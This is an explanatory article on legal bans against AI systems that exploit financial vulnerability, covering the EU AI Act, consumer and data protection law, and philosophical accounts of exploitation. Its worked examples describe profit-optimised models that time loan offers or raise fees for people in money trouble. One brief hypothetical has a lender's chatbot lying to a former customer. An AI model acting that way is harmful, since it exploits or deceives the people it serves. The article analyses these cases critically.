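# Bans on AI systems that exploit financial vulnerability: definitions, proxies, detection and enforcement

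## How an AI system can profit from a person's money trouble

Many legal systems restrict how businesses may treat customers who are short of money. Consumer law forbids unfair and aggressive selling, financial law caps interest or makes lenders state the cost of credit, and data protection law limits what firms may do with personal records. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets common rules for artificial intelligence, adds a prohibition on AI systems that exploit the vulnerability of people in "a specific social or economic situation". The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

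A person is in financial distress when they cannot, or can barely, meet regular payments or debts from income and savings. Financial vulnerability is a broader term for being more easily harmed or steered by others because of one's economic situation, whether lasting or temporary. Someone who has never missed a payment can still be financially vulnerable, for instance in the month after losing a job. Exploitation means using a person's vulnerability for gain in a way that is unfair or harmful to them, and each body of law differs on what counts as exploitation.

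A shopkeeper can notice in person that a customer is desperate. Predictive models let a firm do the same with a million customers its staff never meet. Sometimes nobody intended the models to do this.

### How a commercial model works

A model here is a program that computes a prediction from data. Engineers start with training data, usually records of past customers and what they later did. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit those records. The firm then enters facts about a current customer, called input data, and gets back an estimate of the chance that this person will click, buy or repay.

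A firm profits from an estimate only when it uses it to make a decision, such as who sees an offer, when, at what price or in what words. To choose among these decisions, the firm also needs an optimisation target, the quantity it trains the model to increase. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) gives engagement, click-through rate and sales as typical targets. Training a model to increase clicks reinforces whatever correlates with clicks in the data, and no step in the procedure examines why people clicked.

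The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, similarly defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it receives, how to ..." such as predictions or decisions. A rule that an employee writes by hand, such as "notify everyone three days before payday", probably falls outside that definition because the software infers nothing.

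The Act divides responsibility between two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority in the course of professional activity. A lender that builds a model and runs it on its own customers is both. If the lender instead licenses a marketing tool that a software company sells under its own name, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The roles are less clear for commissioned work. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the phrase "have an AI system developed" does not specify how much control over an outside developer makes the client a provider.

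### The loan-offer example

The app in the loan-offer example, which lends small sums until payday, is invented, but similar products exist. *Developments in the Paycheck Advance Market*, a study by the US federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), used data from eight companies that advance wages. It described the advances as distinct from payday loans but similar to them in important respects.

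The invented app lends €100 for a flat fee of €5 and collects both from the user's bank account on payday. Its model receives data on how often and at what hour each user checks their balance, and how many days remain until payday. The data does not label users as financially distressed, and the firm keeps no such label. The model is optimised for profit per notification, which is the average amount the firm earns each time it sends a user a loan offer.

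A little arithmetic shows where that target leads. Write *a* for the chance that a user accepts the offer and *d* for the chance that a user who borrows never repays. Leaving aside the firm's other costs, the expected profit from one notification is

*a* × [(1 − *d*) × €5 − *d* × €100].

Suppose one user checked their balance once this week, at noon, with twenty days to go until payday. The model estimates *a* at 1 per cent and *d* at 1 per cent, so the notification is worth about 4 cents. Another user has checked nine times since yesterday, mostly after midnight, and payday is four days away. For this user, the model estimates *a* at 12 per cent and *d* at 2 per cent. The notification is now worth about 35 cents, nearly nine times as much, even though the second user is the worse credit risk.

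At these prices, lending loses money once the default rate *d* passes 5/105, a little under 5 per cent. The target steers offers away from the people in the deepest trouble if their default rate is above that level, but can steer offers toward them if it is below. An app that collects repayments directly from incoming wages can keep *d* low enough to profit from people a bank would turn away.

Repeat borrowing adds to the profit. In *New data show apps multiply costs and financial insecurity for borrowers*, the Center for Responsible Lending, a US group that campaigns against high-cost credit, reports on the bank transactions of thousands of app users over the year after their first loan. On average, they doubled how often they borrowed. The increase could reflect growing need, the effect of the apps' own offers, or both.

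### Proxies

The app's model can come close to identifying distress because its input data contain proxies, which are data that stand in for facts the system lacks. The postcode is a familiar example. Incomes differ between neighbourhoods, so a model that receives only addresses can sort people roughly by income. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* illustrates the ban with an algorithm that directs advertisements for predatory financial products at people who live in low-income postcodes and are in a dire financial situation.

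Balance checks are another kind of proxy. A person who fears that the rent payment will bounce has a reason to check the account repeatedly, but so does someone waiting for a tax refund, and a nurse on night shifts may check at three in the morning because that is when the break falls. Any one of these patterns is weak evidence of money trouble, but frequent checks late at night, a few days before payday, leave far fewer explanations. Because the pattern of checks can change overnight, while a postcode stays the same until a person moves house, it can show when in the month a person may be short of money.

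Inferred distress means that a model has in effect worked out from proxies that someone is in trouble, whether or not the system contains a label for it. Strümke and colleagues describe how such an inference can cause harm that nobody planned. A platform that maximises engagement supplies more of whatever holds a user's attention. For most people this is harmless, like ever more specific taco recipes. For a depressed user it may mean a growing stream of hopeless content, which raises engagement and may deepen the depression. In their account, the vulnerable state has become entangled with the optimisation target. They are concerned mainly with psychological conditions, but the mechanism needs only a state that shows in behaviour and makes that behaviour more profitable, such as being short of cash before payday.

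### Four things the app might do

If the model's estimates track financial distress, the firm can use them in several ways, which differ in the harm they do and the rules that apply to them.

An AI system could refuse to lend to users in financial distress. They might then complain of being excluded, although a refusal may also spare someone a debt they cannot repay. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, places systems that score a person's creditworthiness for consumer credit in the AI Act's high-risk class. Systems in that class are lawful but carry extra obligations.

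An AI system could charge financially distressed users more for a loan. Part of the higher fee may cover a higher risk of default, but part may reflect only that a person with an electricity bill due tomorrow does not shop around. The borrower cannot tell from the fee how large each part is.

An AI system could send financially distressed users more offers of wage advances at the ordinary price. They would pay the same fee per loan as everyone else, but the harm would build up as they borrowed repeatedly, because each advance leaves a gap in the next wage payment and they take another to fill it.

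The firm could also time its offers for when a person is least able to refuse, without changing their price or number. For example, every user might get two notifications a month, but comfortable users get theirs on a Friday afternoon, when they are planning the weekend, while distressed users get theirs after midnight, four days before payday. An auditor who counted the offers in each group would find no difference.

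An AI system optimised for profit per notification learns mainly to time its messages well. It learns to refuse customers only when defaults become expensive, and to raise prices only if the firm lets it set the fee. The European Commission's examples exclude personalised marketing offers from the AI Act's high-risk class, as long as the classification of customers is not used to assess their creditworthiness. A lender may therefore face heavier obligations for a model that rejects loan applicants than for one that targets people with offers. A system outside the high-risk class can still fall under the Act's prohibitions.

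### Which bodies of law apply

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that no provider or deployer may engage in, including exploiting a person's economic situation if it materially distorts behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Authorities must judge each case on its facts. According to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission's guidelines help authorities but do not bind them, and the Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Legislators can also add to the list. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

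Consumer protection law sets general standards of fair dealing that apply whatever technology a trader uses. The main EU instrument is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which forbids misleading and aggressive practices and usually judges them by their effect on an average consumer who is reasonably informed and observant. An authority must prove only that a practice was likely to change consumers' decisions, not that it did. The UK has similar rules, and US law forbids unfair, deceptive and, in consumer finance, abusive practices. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would extend the test of vulnerability to any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Parliament and the member states'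 governments have not yet taken positions on it.

Financial regulation applies to the product. It may require a lender to hold a licence, disclose the full cost, check that the borrower can repay or keep below a maximum rate, but most of these duties depend on the product counting as credit. In the United States, it is disputed whether app-based advances do. The Center for Responsible Lending (2025) wants states to treat all of them as credit and to count "tips" and fees for instant access as finance charges, so that interest caps apply. Under a CFPB advisory opinion, tips and such fees are generally not finance charges. The National Consumer Law Center's *Earned Wage Payday Loans Are Loans Despite CFPB's Claim* criticises that opinion for inviting loopholes in state interest-rate laws. The same advocacy group argues in a later report that these lenders deceive borrowers and make free options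 illusory, "whether or not](National Consumer Law Center)" the advances are legally credit.

Data protection law governs how a firm handles personal data, whatever the firm sells. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires all processing of personal data to be fair. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains this as a bar on processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. That threshold is lower than the AI Act's "significant harm", since a decision can affect someone significantly without harming them. The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive categories of data such as health and religion, but not to a person's bank balance.

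### A condition in law, a correlation in the model

Where these laws protect vulnerable people, they refer to a condition such as poverty, over-indebtedness or a misfortune that clouds judgment. The app's model contains numbers that link balance checks, hours and days to profit, but no such condition. The firm can truthfully state that it never collected data on distress and never asked for distressed customers. Strümke and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that a model that was not built to detect a vulnerability has not formed an internal representation of one and used it to reach its target.

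How much the firm's ignorance matters depends on the law. The AI Act's ban applies whether distorting a person's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a firm can breach it without intending to. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed Digital Fairness Act's ban on harmful pricing based on profiling would protect a vulnerable consumer only where the trader knows of the vulnerability "with reasonable certainty", and traders would not have to process extra data to find out.

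Because the model does not account for causes, it also may not distinguish people who have a claim to the law's protection from people who do not. The tenant afraid of a bounced rent payment has such a claim and the nurse on night shifts does not, but their input data, and therefore their scores, may be identical. Both then receive the offer at 3:10 a.m. The nurse dismisses it, or borrows €100 and hardly notices the fee. The tenant borrows because the rent is due, and will be €105 short when the next wages arrive.

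## Who counts as financially vulnerable

EU consumer law has had a special rule for vulnerable consumers since 2005, but its definition does not mention poverty, debt or unemployment. Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers any "clearly identifiable group" of consumers who are particularly vulnerable to a practice or product "because of their mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the trader could reasonably foresee this. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) reports that legal scholars disagree about whether this list is exhaustive.

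The rule also gives weaker protection than its wording suggests. Courts normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer. If a trader aims a practice at a vulnerable group and it is likely to distort only that group's behaviour, courts instead judge it by its effect on the group's average member. Aiming a practice at such a group is not unfair in itself. Helberger and colleagues describe the practical role of the vulnerability criterion as "extremely limited".

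The listed traits are all characteristics of the consumer that affect how well that person can judge an offer. But someone in financial trouble may judge an offer perfectly well. The tenant in the loan-offer example knows that borrowing €100 costs €5, and accepts because the rent is due and nobody else will lend the money by morning. The legal scholar Cartwright, on whom Helberger and colleagues draw, separates informational vulnerability, which is trouble understanding an offer, from four other kinds, which are roughly being easy to push (pressure), having few alternatives (supply), having little chance of a remedy (redress) and being badly hurt by a mistake (impact). The directive deals with informational vulnerability, but the tenant's vulnerability comes from pressure, a lack of other lenders and the damage that even a small loss would do.

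Five more people who might use the app can serve to test this definition and its rivals:

- A benefit claimant has lived on means-tested benefits for six years.
- A surgeon earns €9,000 a month and can no longer keep up the repayments on four loans.
- A warehouse worker has a steady job and no debts, but only €14 left three days before payday.
- A manager lost a well-paid job last week and has savings for two months.
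- A pensioner has €60,000 in the bank and goes most weeks without a conversation.

Of the five people, only the pensioner has an obvious claim to special protection under Article 5(3), on grounds of age, and the pensioner is the only one without money worries.

### How "economic situation" entered the AI Act

The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability started from a similar list. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, 2023) quotes the Commission's 2021 proposal, which covered the vulnerabilities of a group "due to their age, physical or mental disability" and counted only physical or psychological harm. A lender that drew poor people into debt could have escaped the ban on both counts, because the proposal listed neither poverty as a ground nor financial loss as a harm.

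The European Parliament's version of 14 June 2023 was much wider. It covered any vulnerabilities of a person or group, including characteristics of their "known or predicted personality traits or social or economic situation". The word "including" made the list open-ended, and the ban now protected individuals as well as groups. "Predicted" would have brought in characteristics that a system had only estimated. The drafting is clumsy, so it is unclear whether "known or predicted" applied to a person's economic situation or only to personality traits. If it applied to economic situation, Parliament's text would have described inferred financial distress almost exactly.

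Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) wanted Parliament to go further. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, they argued that the Act should protect a person's whole psychological profile, because any list of traits would soon be out of date. They pointed out that a system can measure or infer many traits that help to manipulate people, such as suggestibility, and that psychologists have yet to discover others.

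The negotiators narrowed the wording in the final text of 2024. They kept the protection of individuals and the reference to economic situation, but dropped personality traits and the words "known or predicted". They also added "specific" before "social or economic situation" and replaced "including" with "due to", which appears to limit the list to age, disability and that situation. The final wording does not specify how a system must learn of a vulnerability, so removing "predicted" did not by itself exclude financial distress that a system infers.

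### What "specific" means

The preamble to the Act gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as two examples of a specific situation. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, objected that these examples leave it unclear whether temporary unemployment, recent migration and short financial crises count. They also found no criteria in the Act for recognising a vulnerable group.

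The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) answered part of the objection. The Commission accepts that the Act does not define vulnerability and reads the word broadly, to include cognitive, emotional, physical and other kinds of susceptibility that can affect a person's ability to make informed decisions. But it counts only susceptibility that results from belonging to one of the three groups. If the benefit claimant also had a gambling habit, an app that exploited only that habit would arguably fall outside this ban, because the vulnerability would have a different cause.

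The European Commission takes "specific" to mean "a legal status or membership to a specific vulnerable social or economic group", rather than something unique to one individual. In principle the category covers relatively stable, long-term characteristics, but temporary circumstances such as unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status "may also be covered". The Commission also gives migrants and refugees as an example, because they often lack a stable legal status and economic stability. It imagines a chatbot that has some migrants among its users, identifies their discontent and pushes them towards extremist views. The example suggests that a vulnerable group need not be the provider's intended audience.

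The European Commission does not count loneliness, because any person may experience it, so it is not specific from a socio-economic perspective. Its universality is a weak reason to exclude it, because any person may also lose a job. The socio-economic reason is sounder, because loneliness, unlike unemployment, is not an economic position. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still breach the Act's separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques.

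The words "may also be covered" leave it unclear whether people with short-term money trouble count. The passage sets no minimum period of unemployment and no level of debt at which a person becomes over-indebted. The European Commission also explains the category partly on the grounds that disadvantaged people have fewer resources and lower digital literacy, which fits the benefit claimant better than the surgeon or the manager.

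Article 7 of the Act sets criteria for the Commission to consider when it adds to the list of high-risk systems. One is whether people are in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer because of "economic or social circumstances", among other things. Galli and Novelli infer from "circumstances" that passing conditions can matter under Article 7. A court comparing this wording with the ban in Article 5 might see a sign that the legislators cared about temporary hardship, or it might conclude that they deliberately chose a narrower phrase for the ban.

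### A situation anyone can fall into

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and lenders, does not start from groups. In the FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), a vulnerable customer is someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take enough care. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk on which every customer has a place, and names four drivers that increase the risk. CPAG's *Vulnerability characteristics and drivers*, a summary by a British anti-poverty charity, explains them:

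- Health means physical or mental conditions that affect a person's ability to carry out everyday tasks.
- Life events include bereavement, job loss and the breakdown of a relationship.
- Resilience, as a driver, means a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks.
- Capability, as a driver, includes little knowledge of financial matters and low confidence in managing money.

The criteria of life events and low resilience cover most financial difficulty without testing a person's status. A manager who loses their job qualifies that day. A surgeon with heavy debt qualifies because heavy debt is a form of low resilience, as are erratic wages and a lack of savings. A worker with €14 in their bank account qualifies only if they have no savings at another bank.

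This definition covers many people. The FCA found that 53 per cent of UK adults had a characteristic of vulnerability in October 2020, during the pandemic, over 3 million more people than in February 2020. The consultancy Yonder cites FCA figures showing that 12.9 million adults lacked financial resilience in May 2022, up from 10.7 million in February 2020.

The FCA can use such a wide definition because a lender breaks no rule merely by having these customers. The FCA expects firms to understand their needs when designing products, training staff and writing letters. A legislator who borrowed the definition for a prohibition would need to narrow it with other conditions, because otherwise the law would ban selling to half the adult population.

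The Commission has moved towards the situational view in its consumer policy, though the directive still has its old list. Helberger and colleagues quote a 2016 Commission definition that traces vulnerability to a consumer's social and behavioural characteristics, personal situation and market environment. It includes consumers who run a higher risk of bad outcomes in the market or are less able to obtain suitable products. In its consultation on a Digital Fairness Act, the Commission gave advertising that exploits "financial challenges" as an example of the problem, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025).

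Outside Article 5(3), the directive's rules on aggressive practices already count it against a trader to knowingly exploit a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. This could help the manager if the shock of losing the job leads to a rash decision and the trader knows of the loss. It would help the worker less, who understands the offer but needs the money. The November 2026 proposal would repeal the directive but re-enact its substance as a regulation, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

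### A relation between seller and customer

Lists of vulnerable groups or life events define vulnerability by the customer's characteristics or circumstances. Helberger and colleagues instead define what they call digital vulnerability by the relation between customer and seller. They start from the philosopher Anderson's definition, under which people are vulnerable to the extent that they cannot prevent events that would undermine what is important to them. How vulnerable someone is therefore depends partly on how much power others have over them.

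Helberger and colleagues separate potential vulnerability from the vulnerability that a person actually experiences. All app users have moods, habits and needs that a seller could use against them, so everyone is potentially vulnerable. This potential becomes actual under certain conditions, which they argue digital sellers can find or create. Software lets a seller change what each customer sees and test which version works best. The relationship often lasts for years, during which the seller keeps learning. Customers also have little privacy, so the seller has plenty of data to learn from.

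In the loan-offer example, the firm has almost no information about the worker when the worker installs the app. A year later, it has records of twelve paydays, every notification the worker opened, and which of those led to a loan. The worker's wages and spending may not have changed, but the firm's model can now estimate the hour when the worker is most likely to accept. The firm could not time a newspaper advertisement for the same loan this way. With the same €14 in the account, the worker is therefore more vulnerable to the app than to the newspaper advertisement, and more vulnerable to the app than a year ago.

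The idea builds on the work of the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who regards vulnerability as an unavoidable consequence of having a body. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) comes close to this view for online markets, finding that most, if not all, consumers may experience vulnerability there. Critics of Fineman such as Cole object that a concept that applies to everyone obscures the needs of particular groups. Helberger and colleagues reply that everyone is potentially vulnerable, but not equally at risk. Users who understand technology can resist more than those who do not, and people's economic conditions affect how well they can respond.

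The reply answers the objection if the aim is only to describe vulnerability, but a court would still need to know how much vulnerability is enough. The concept also fits money trouble less well than it fits health apps and games, two of the examples Helberger and colleagues use. They argue that few consumers enter digital markets already vulnerable because of their personal characteristics alone. The benefit claimant, however, was short of money before installing anything, and the firm learns from the app when the shortage is worst.

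Reformers have tried to write the idea into consumer law. The research group DSA Observatory (2026) proposed making the exploitation of digital vulnerability a breach of professional diligence, the standard of care that the directive expects of traders. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called in its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for a new definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. The Commission's proposal contains new prohibitions on manipulative design, which protect people whether or not they belong to a vulnerable group. Domínguez de Olazábal argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users.

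Galli and Novelli suggest treating a person's interaction with an AI system as itself a "specific social situation" under the AI Act, which would bring the relational view into the ban without an amendment. The Commission's later reading requires a legal status or membership of a group, which leaves little room for this approach.

### The five people compared

The definitions give these results for the five people. "Possibly" means the result depends on further facts or on an unsettled reading of the law.

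| Person | Consumer directive, Article 5(3) | Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act | AI Act in the European Commission's reading | FCA drivers | Digital vulnerability (Helberger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claimant | No | Yes | Probably: stable disadvantage | Yes: resilience | Yes, though the poverty came first |
| Indebted surgeon | No | Yes | Possibly: over-indebtedness | Yes: resilience | Yes, once a seller can detect the strain |
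| Worker before payday | No | Yes | Doubtful: no status or settled group | Yes, if there are no other savings | Yes: the clearest case |
| Redundant manager | No | Yes | Possibly: temporary unemployment | Yes: life event | Yes, once a seller can detect the job loss |
| Lonely pensioner | Possibly: age | Probably: open list | Possibly for age, not for loneliness | Possibly: emotional resilience | Yes, if a seller can tell when the loneliness is worst |

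The definitions differ most on the worker's case. Parliament's draft would have covered it, because being almost out of money is an economic situation and the draft did not require a "specific" one. Under the European Commission's reading, the worker has no relevant legal status and belongs to no group that the guidelines name. A lawyer for the worker could cite Galli and Novelli, who describe a group as people with shared characteristics or experiences that make them susceptible to harm, and who include temporary financial crises among these. A lawyer for the app would answer that a shortage of money lasting from the 27th to the 1st is too brief to define a group.

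The pensioner's age is not enough either. The European Commission bases the protection of older people on reduced cognitive capacity and difficulty with complex technology, so a pensioner with neither may not qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban on manipulation can cover vulnerable people outside the three groups, but it applies only to subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. It might therefore not cover an honest offer that arrives on a lonely evening.

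### A narrow list or a broad definition

Supporters of a narrow list appeal to legal certainty. They argue that because the AI Act prohibits a practice outright, a firm should be able to tell in advance which of its customers the ban protects. A court can check whether someone is unemployed or receives benefits, whereas a spectrum of risk has no obvious cutoff. The blog Transformative Private Law points out that vulnerability has no universally accepted boundaries and that drawing them involves political choices. That would imply that legislators should make those choices rather than enforcement officials. But the legislators behind the AI Act chose an open phrase and gave non-exhaustive examples. A list would also give firms only limited certainty, because a firm that does not record who is unemployed cannot tell which of its users the list covers.

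A broad definition may also label people against their wishes. The British Government Debt Management Function's *Debt management vulnerability toolkit for service and policy managers* acknowledges that many people do not identify with the term "vulnerable". Firms that owe vulnerable customers special treatment may also have to collect more data about customers to identify them. CIPL, a data policy think tank, warns in *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) that new vulnerability rules would be redundant and would harm privacy.

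Yet scholars also say that lists stigmatise people. Helberger and colleagues cite several who find it patronising to single out certain groups as weak. Both problems come from labelling individuals, which a ban on exploitation need not require. The app's owner could stop using late-night balance checks to time offers, and would not need to record which users are poor.

The best argument for a broad definition is that money trouble comes and goes. Hasler, Streeter and Valdes (2022) cite evidence from the United States that swings in income and spending are among the primary causes of financial vulnerability. They also cite 2015 figures showing that 55 per cent of American households had liquid savings worth less than one month's income. These figures don't measure how long difficulties last, but they suggest that trouble can reach far beyond people with a recognised status. A list based on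 status would miss a worker who runs short every month, even though an app's data would show each shortage as it began.

To apply the ban, an authority must show exploitation, material distortion and actual or likely significant harm, as well as vulnerability. A generous reading of "specific situation" would therefore prohibit fewer loans than it seems to. This weakens the objection from defenders of a narrow list that treating everyone who runs short as vulnerable might make ordinary lending risky for the lender. They can point out that nearly everyone runs short at some point, and that an advance before payday may be just what the worker needs. But a strict reading excludes the worker before anyone has looked at what the app did.

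A middle course is possible. Money Wise's *Financial vulnerability*, a Dutch literature study from 2020, accepts that anyone can have a financial setback but finds that some groups are at greater risk. It identifies financial vulnerability by features such as difficulty making ends meet, payment arrears and a low or precarious income. People who run out of money before most paydays would form such a group. Each shortage lasts only a few days, but the pattern is stable enough to resemble the long-term characteristics the Commission has in mind, and the app's records would contain evidence of it.

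## What separates exploitation from ordinary selling, lending and pricing

Most sellers profit from somebody's need. Bakers sell to hungry people, surgeons treat sick people, and lenders serve people who need money. Profiting from a vulnerable customer is therefore not enough to make a firm exploitative. Philosophers disagree about what else exploitation requires, and so about which loans are exploitative.

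### Unfair advantage and the fair price

Most accounts start from the idea that exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer drew attention to the mutually beneficial kind in a 1996 book. For example, a trader might charge a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The price is unfair, but both gain from the sale because the trader makes money and the hiker survives.

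Whether such a deal hurts the weaker side depends on what it is compared with. Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, imagines two people who live off common land and earn 5 units of goods each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other. Output rises, and the owner ends up with 100 units and the worker with 6. The worker has one unit more than before, but 47 fewer than an equal split of the new output would bring.

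Calling the worker exploited requires a standard for a fair deal. The obvious standard, an equal split of the gains, gives an absurd result in the desert example. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, the hiker receives 99.9 per cent of the benefit from the sale and would therefore be exploiting the water seller. By the same standard, the tenant in the loan-offer example would be exploiting the app if €100 tonight prevented an eviction that would cost thousands.

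Wertheimer proposed instead that the fair price is what the good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's ignorance or special difficulties. John Locke took a similar view in 1661. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with normal supplies, because everyone in the hungry town faces the same price. But he thought it unfair to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. Locke objected to basing a price on one buyer's plight, and a model that sets a separate price for each customer can do so for every customer.

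The fair-price account has counterexamples. A person who forgot lunch will pay more for a sandwich than someone who remembered, and few would call that unfair. Vrousalis adds that a very poor seller does not seem to exploit a very rich buyer by asking for far more than the competitive price. A high price seems to matter most when the buyer is also the weaker party.

### Three borrowers and two prices

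Suppose a lender uses a model to set the fee for a €200 loan over 30 days. Each loan costs the lender €5 to run. The lender also has an expected loss on each borrower, which is the average amount it loses on similar borrowers because some do not repay. The margin is the fee minus both costs.

| Borrower | Running costs | Expected loss | Fee | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €5 | €10 | €20 | €5 |
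| B | €5 | €10 | €40 | €25 |
| C | €5 | €30 | €40 | €5 |

Lending to B costs the same as lending to A, but the model sets B's fee twice as high because it predicts that B will accept, since the rent is due tomorrow and B has nowhere else to borrow. C also pays €20 more than A, but this covers a higher risk of default, while B's extra €20 reflects only predicted need. An auditor who compared only the fees would treat B and C alike, and might worry more about C, who looks poorer on paper. Comparing margins would show that the lender earns more from B.

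The comparison fits Wertheimer's account. If several lenders knew B's true cost and B had time to shop around, they would undercut one another until B paid about what A pays.

But the margin does not show why B accepts. Bar-Gill (2019) notes that willingness to pay depends partly on preferences and partly on misperceptions. He argues that setting personal prices according to preferences harms consumers but increases efficiency, while targeting misperceptions that inflate demand harms them more and may also reduce efficiency. B might accept a €40 fee, wrongly believing that one month will be enough to repay. A well-paid customer who never reads fees might accept it as well, and the model could give both the same score.

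In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill considers some price adjustments reasonable because they let more people buy at a price that matches how much they value the item and what they can afford. In financial distress, how much a person values a loan may not match what they can afford. B values the loan highly because the rent is due, but can afford less than A. A lender that priced by ability to pay would charge B less than A, but this lender charges B twice as much.

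### A fairly priced loan can still be ruinous

Borrower C's loan passes the margin test. An expected loss of €30 on €200 corresponds to roughly a 15 per cent chance that the lender loses the whole sum. The fee covers the lender for that risk but does not protect C. Suppose C can pay only the fee at the end of each month and renews the loan four times. After five months, C has paid €200 in fees and still owes €200. The lender has earned a margin of €25 over those five months, the same as it earns from B in one month.

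The test also misses any advantage that a firm takes by means other than price. The app in the loan-offer example charges everybody €5 per advance and gains by choosing when to send the offer. Costs are not always neutral either, because they can include the expense of finding people in need. If the lender in the pricing example spent €15 on data and messages to find each borrower like B, that spending would absorb most of the extra charge, and its accounts would show a margin of only €10 on B's loan.

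### A duty to protect people in one's power

The philosopher Robert Goodin judges exploitation by how the stronger party behaves, whatever the price. He defines it as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so". He names four such situations: the other person has given up competing, is no match for the stronger party, cannot compete at all, or has suffered a grave misfortune that gives the stronger party its advantage. In all four, he argues, the stronger party has a duty to protect the weaker one, whatever caused the weakness. The duty grows with the stronger party's power to affect the other's interests.

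Goodin's account can explain what is wrong with C's loan. The lender knows from its own data that C cannot repay, yet renews the loan month after month. It is using C's misfortune for gain, even though the price covers little more than cost. The account also fits the loan-offer example, because a firm that can estimate when the tenant is desperate has considerable power over them.

Critics say the account covers too much. Vrousalis, drawing on the philosopher Richard Arneson, notes that it seems to count rich surgeons and gardeners as exploiters, because they profit from the poor state of a person's liver or patio. Ferguson's *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) raises a moral hazard problem. If others must refrain from taking advantage of a person no matter how that person got into trouble, people can take risks and leave others to bear part of the loss. Someone who gambled away the rent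 would be owed the same restraint as someone who lost a job.

Moral hazard is a stronger objection to a duty to subsidise people than to a duty not to overcharge them. A lender that charges B €20 instead of €40 still earns its usual €5, so it bears no cost for B's past choices. On a middle position, people who caused their own trouble may have to accept worse terms, but only within limits.

Vrousalis tries to narrow Goodin's idea by requiring domination. On his view, surgeons have power over patients but normally use it to serve the patients' existing goal of health. An exploiter gets others to act because of the power itself, and profits from their subordination. By this standard, an app user who borrows once and deletes the app is hardly dominated, while a user whose wages the app collects every payday, and who must borrow again to fill the gap, is closer to being dominated.

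Price and power tests leave open whether a firm can exploit people without realising it. Ferguson argues that exploitation requires both an unfair gain and that the party who gains believes, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs the other. Without the second condition, he thinks, almost every transaction would count, since few prices are exactly fair and often nobody can tell which side got too much. "Ought to have believed" can apply to a firm that never used its model to identify who was in distress. If the firm's own records show that most people who accept its midnight offers borrow again after payday, it has had evidence of what it is doing.

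### Manipulation, deception and discrimination

A firm that exploits people often also manipulates, deceives or discriminates against them, but it can do any one of these without the others.

In Vrousalis's example of pure exploitation, a passer-by finds someone in a pit, could easily help, and offers to do so for a million euros. The passer-by hides nothing, tells no lies and would make the same offer to anyone in the pit.

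Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. A charity's free savings app, for example, could secretly learn when each user is feeling sentimental and then send a true message about saving for the children. This would manipulate users, who don't realise how the app is steering them, without exploiting them, because the charity makes no money from their deposits.

Deception means creating a false impression. It overlaps with manipulation, because a lie that changes someone's decision is usually a hidden influence as well. But a lie can be deceptive without being manipulative if there is no decision to influence. For example, a lender's chatbot might tell a former customer that engineers are investigating an old fault when nobody is, although the customer has nothing left to decide and the lender gains nothing from the lie.

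The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discrimination as wrongly depriving people of an opportunity because of a characteristic irrelevant to the decision. A lender that openly refuses a creditworthy applicant because of their ethnic origin discriminates against the applicant but does not exploit them, since it gives up a profitable loan and gains nothing from the refusal.

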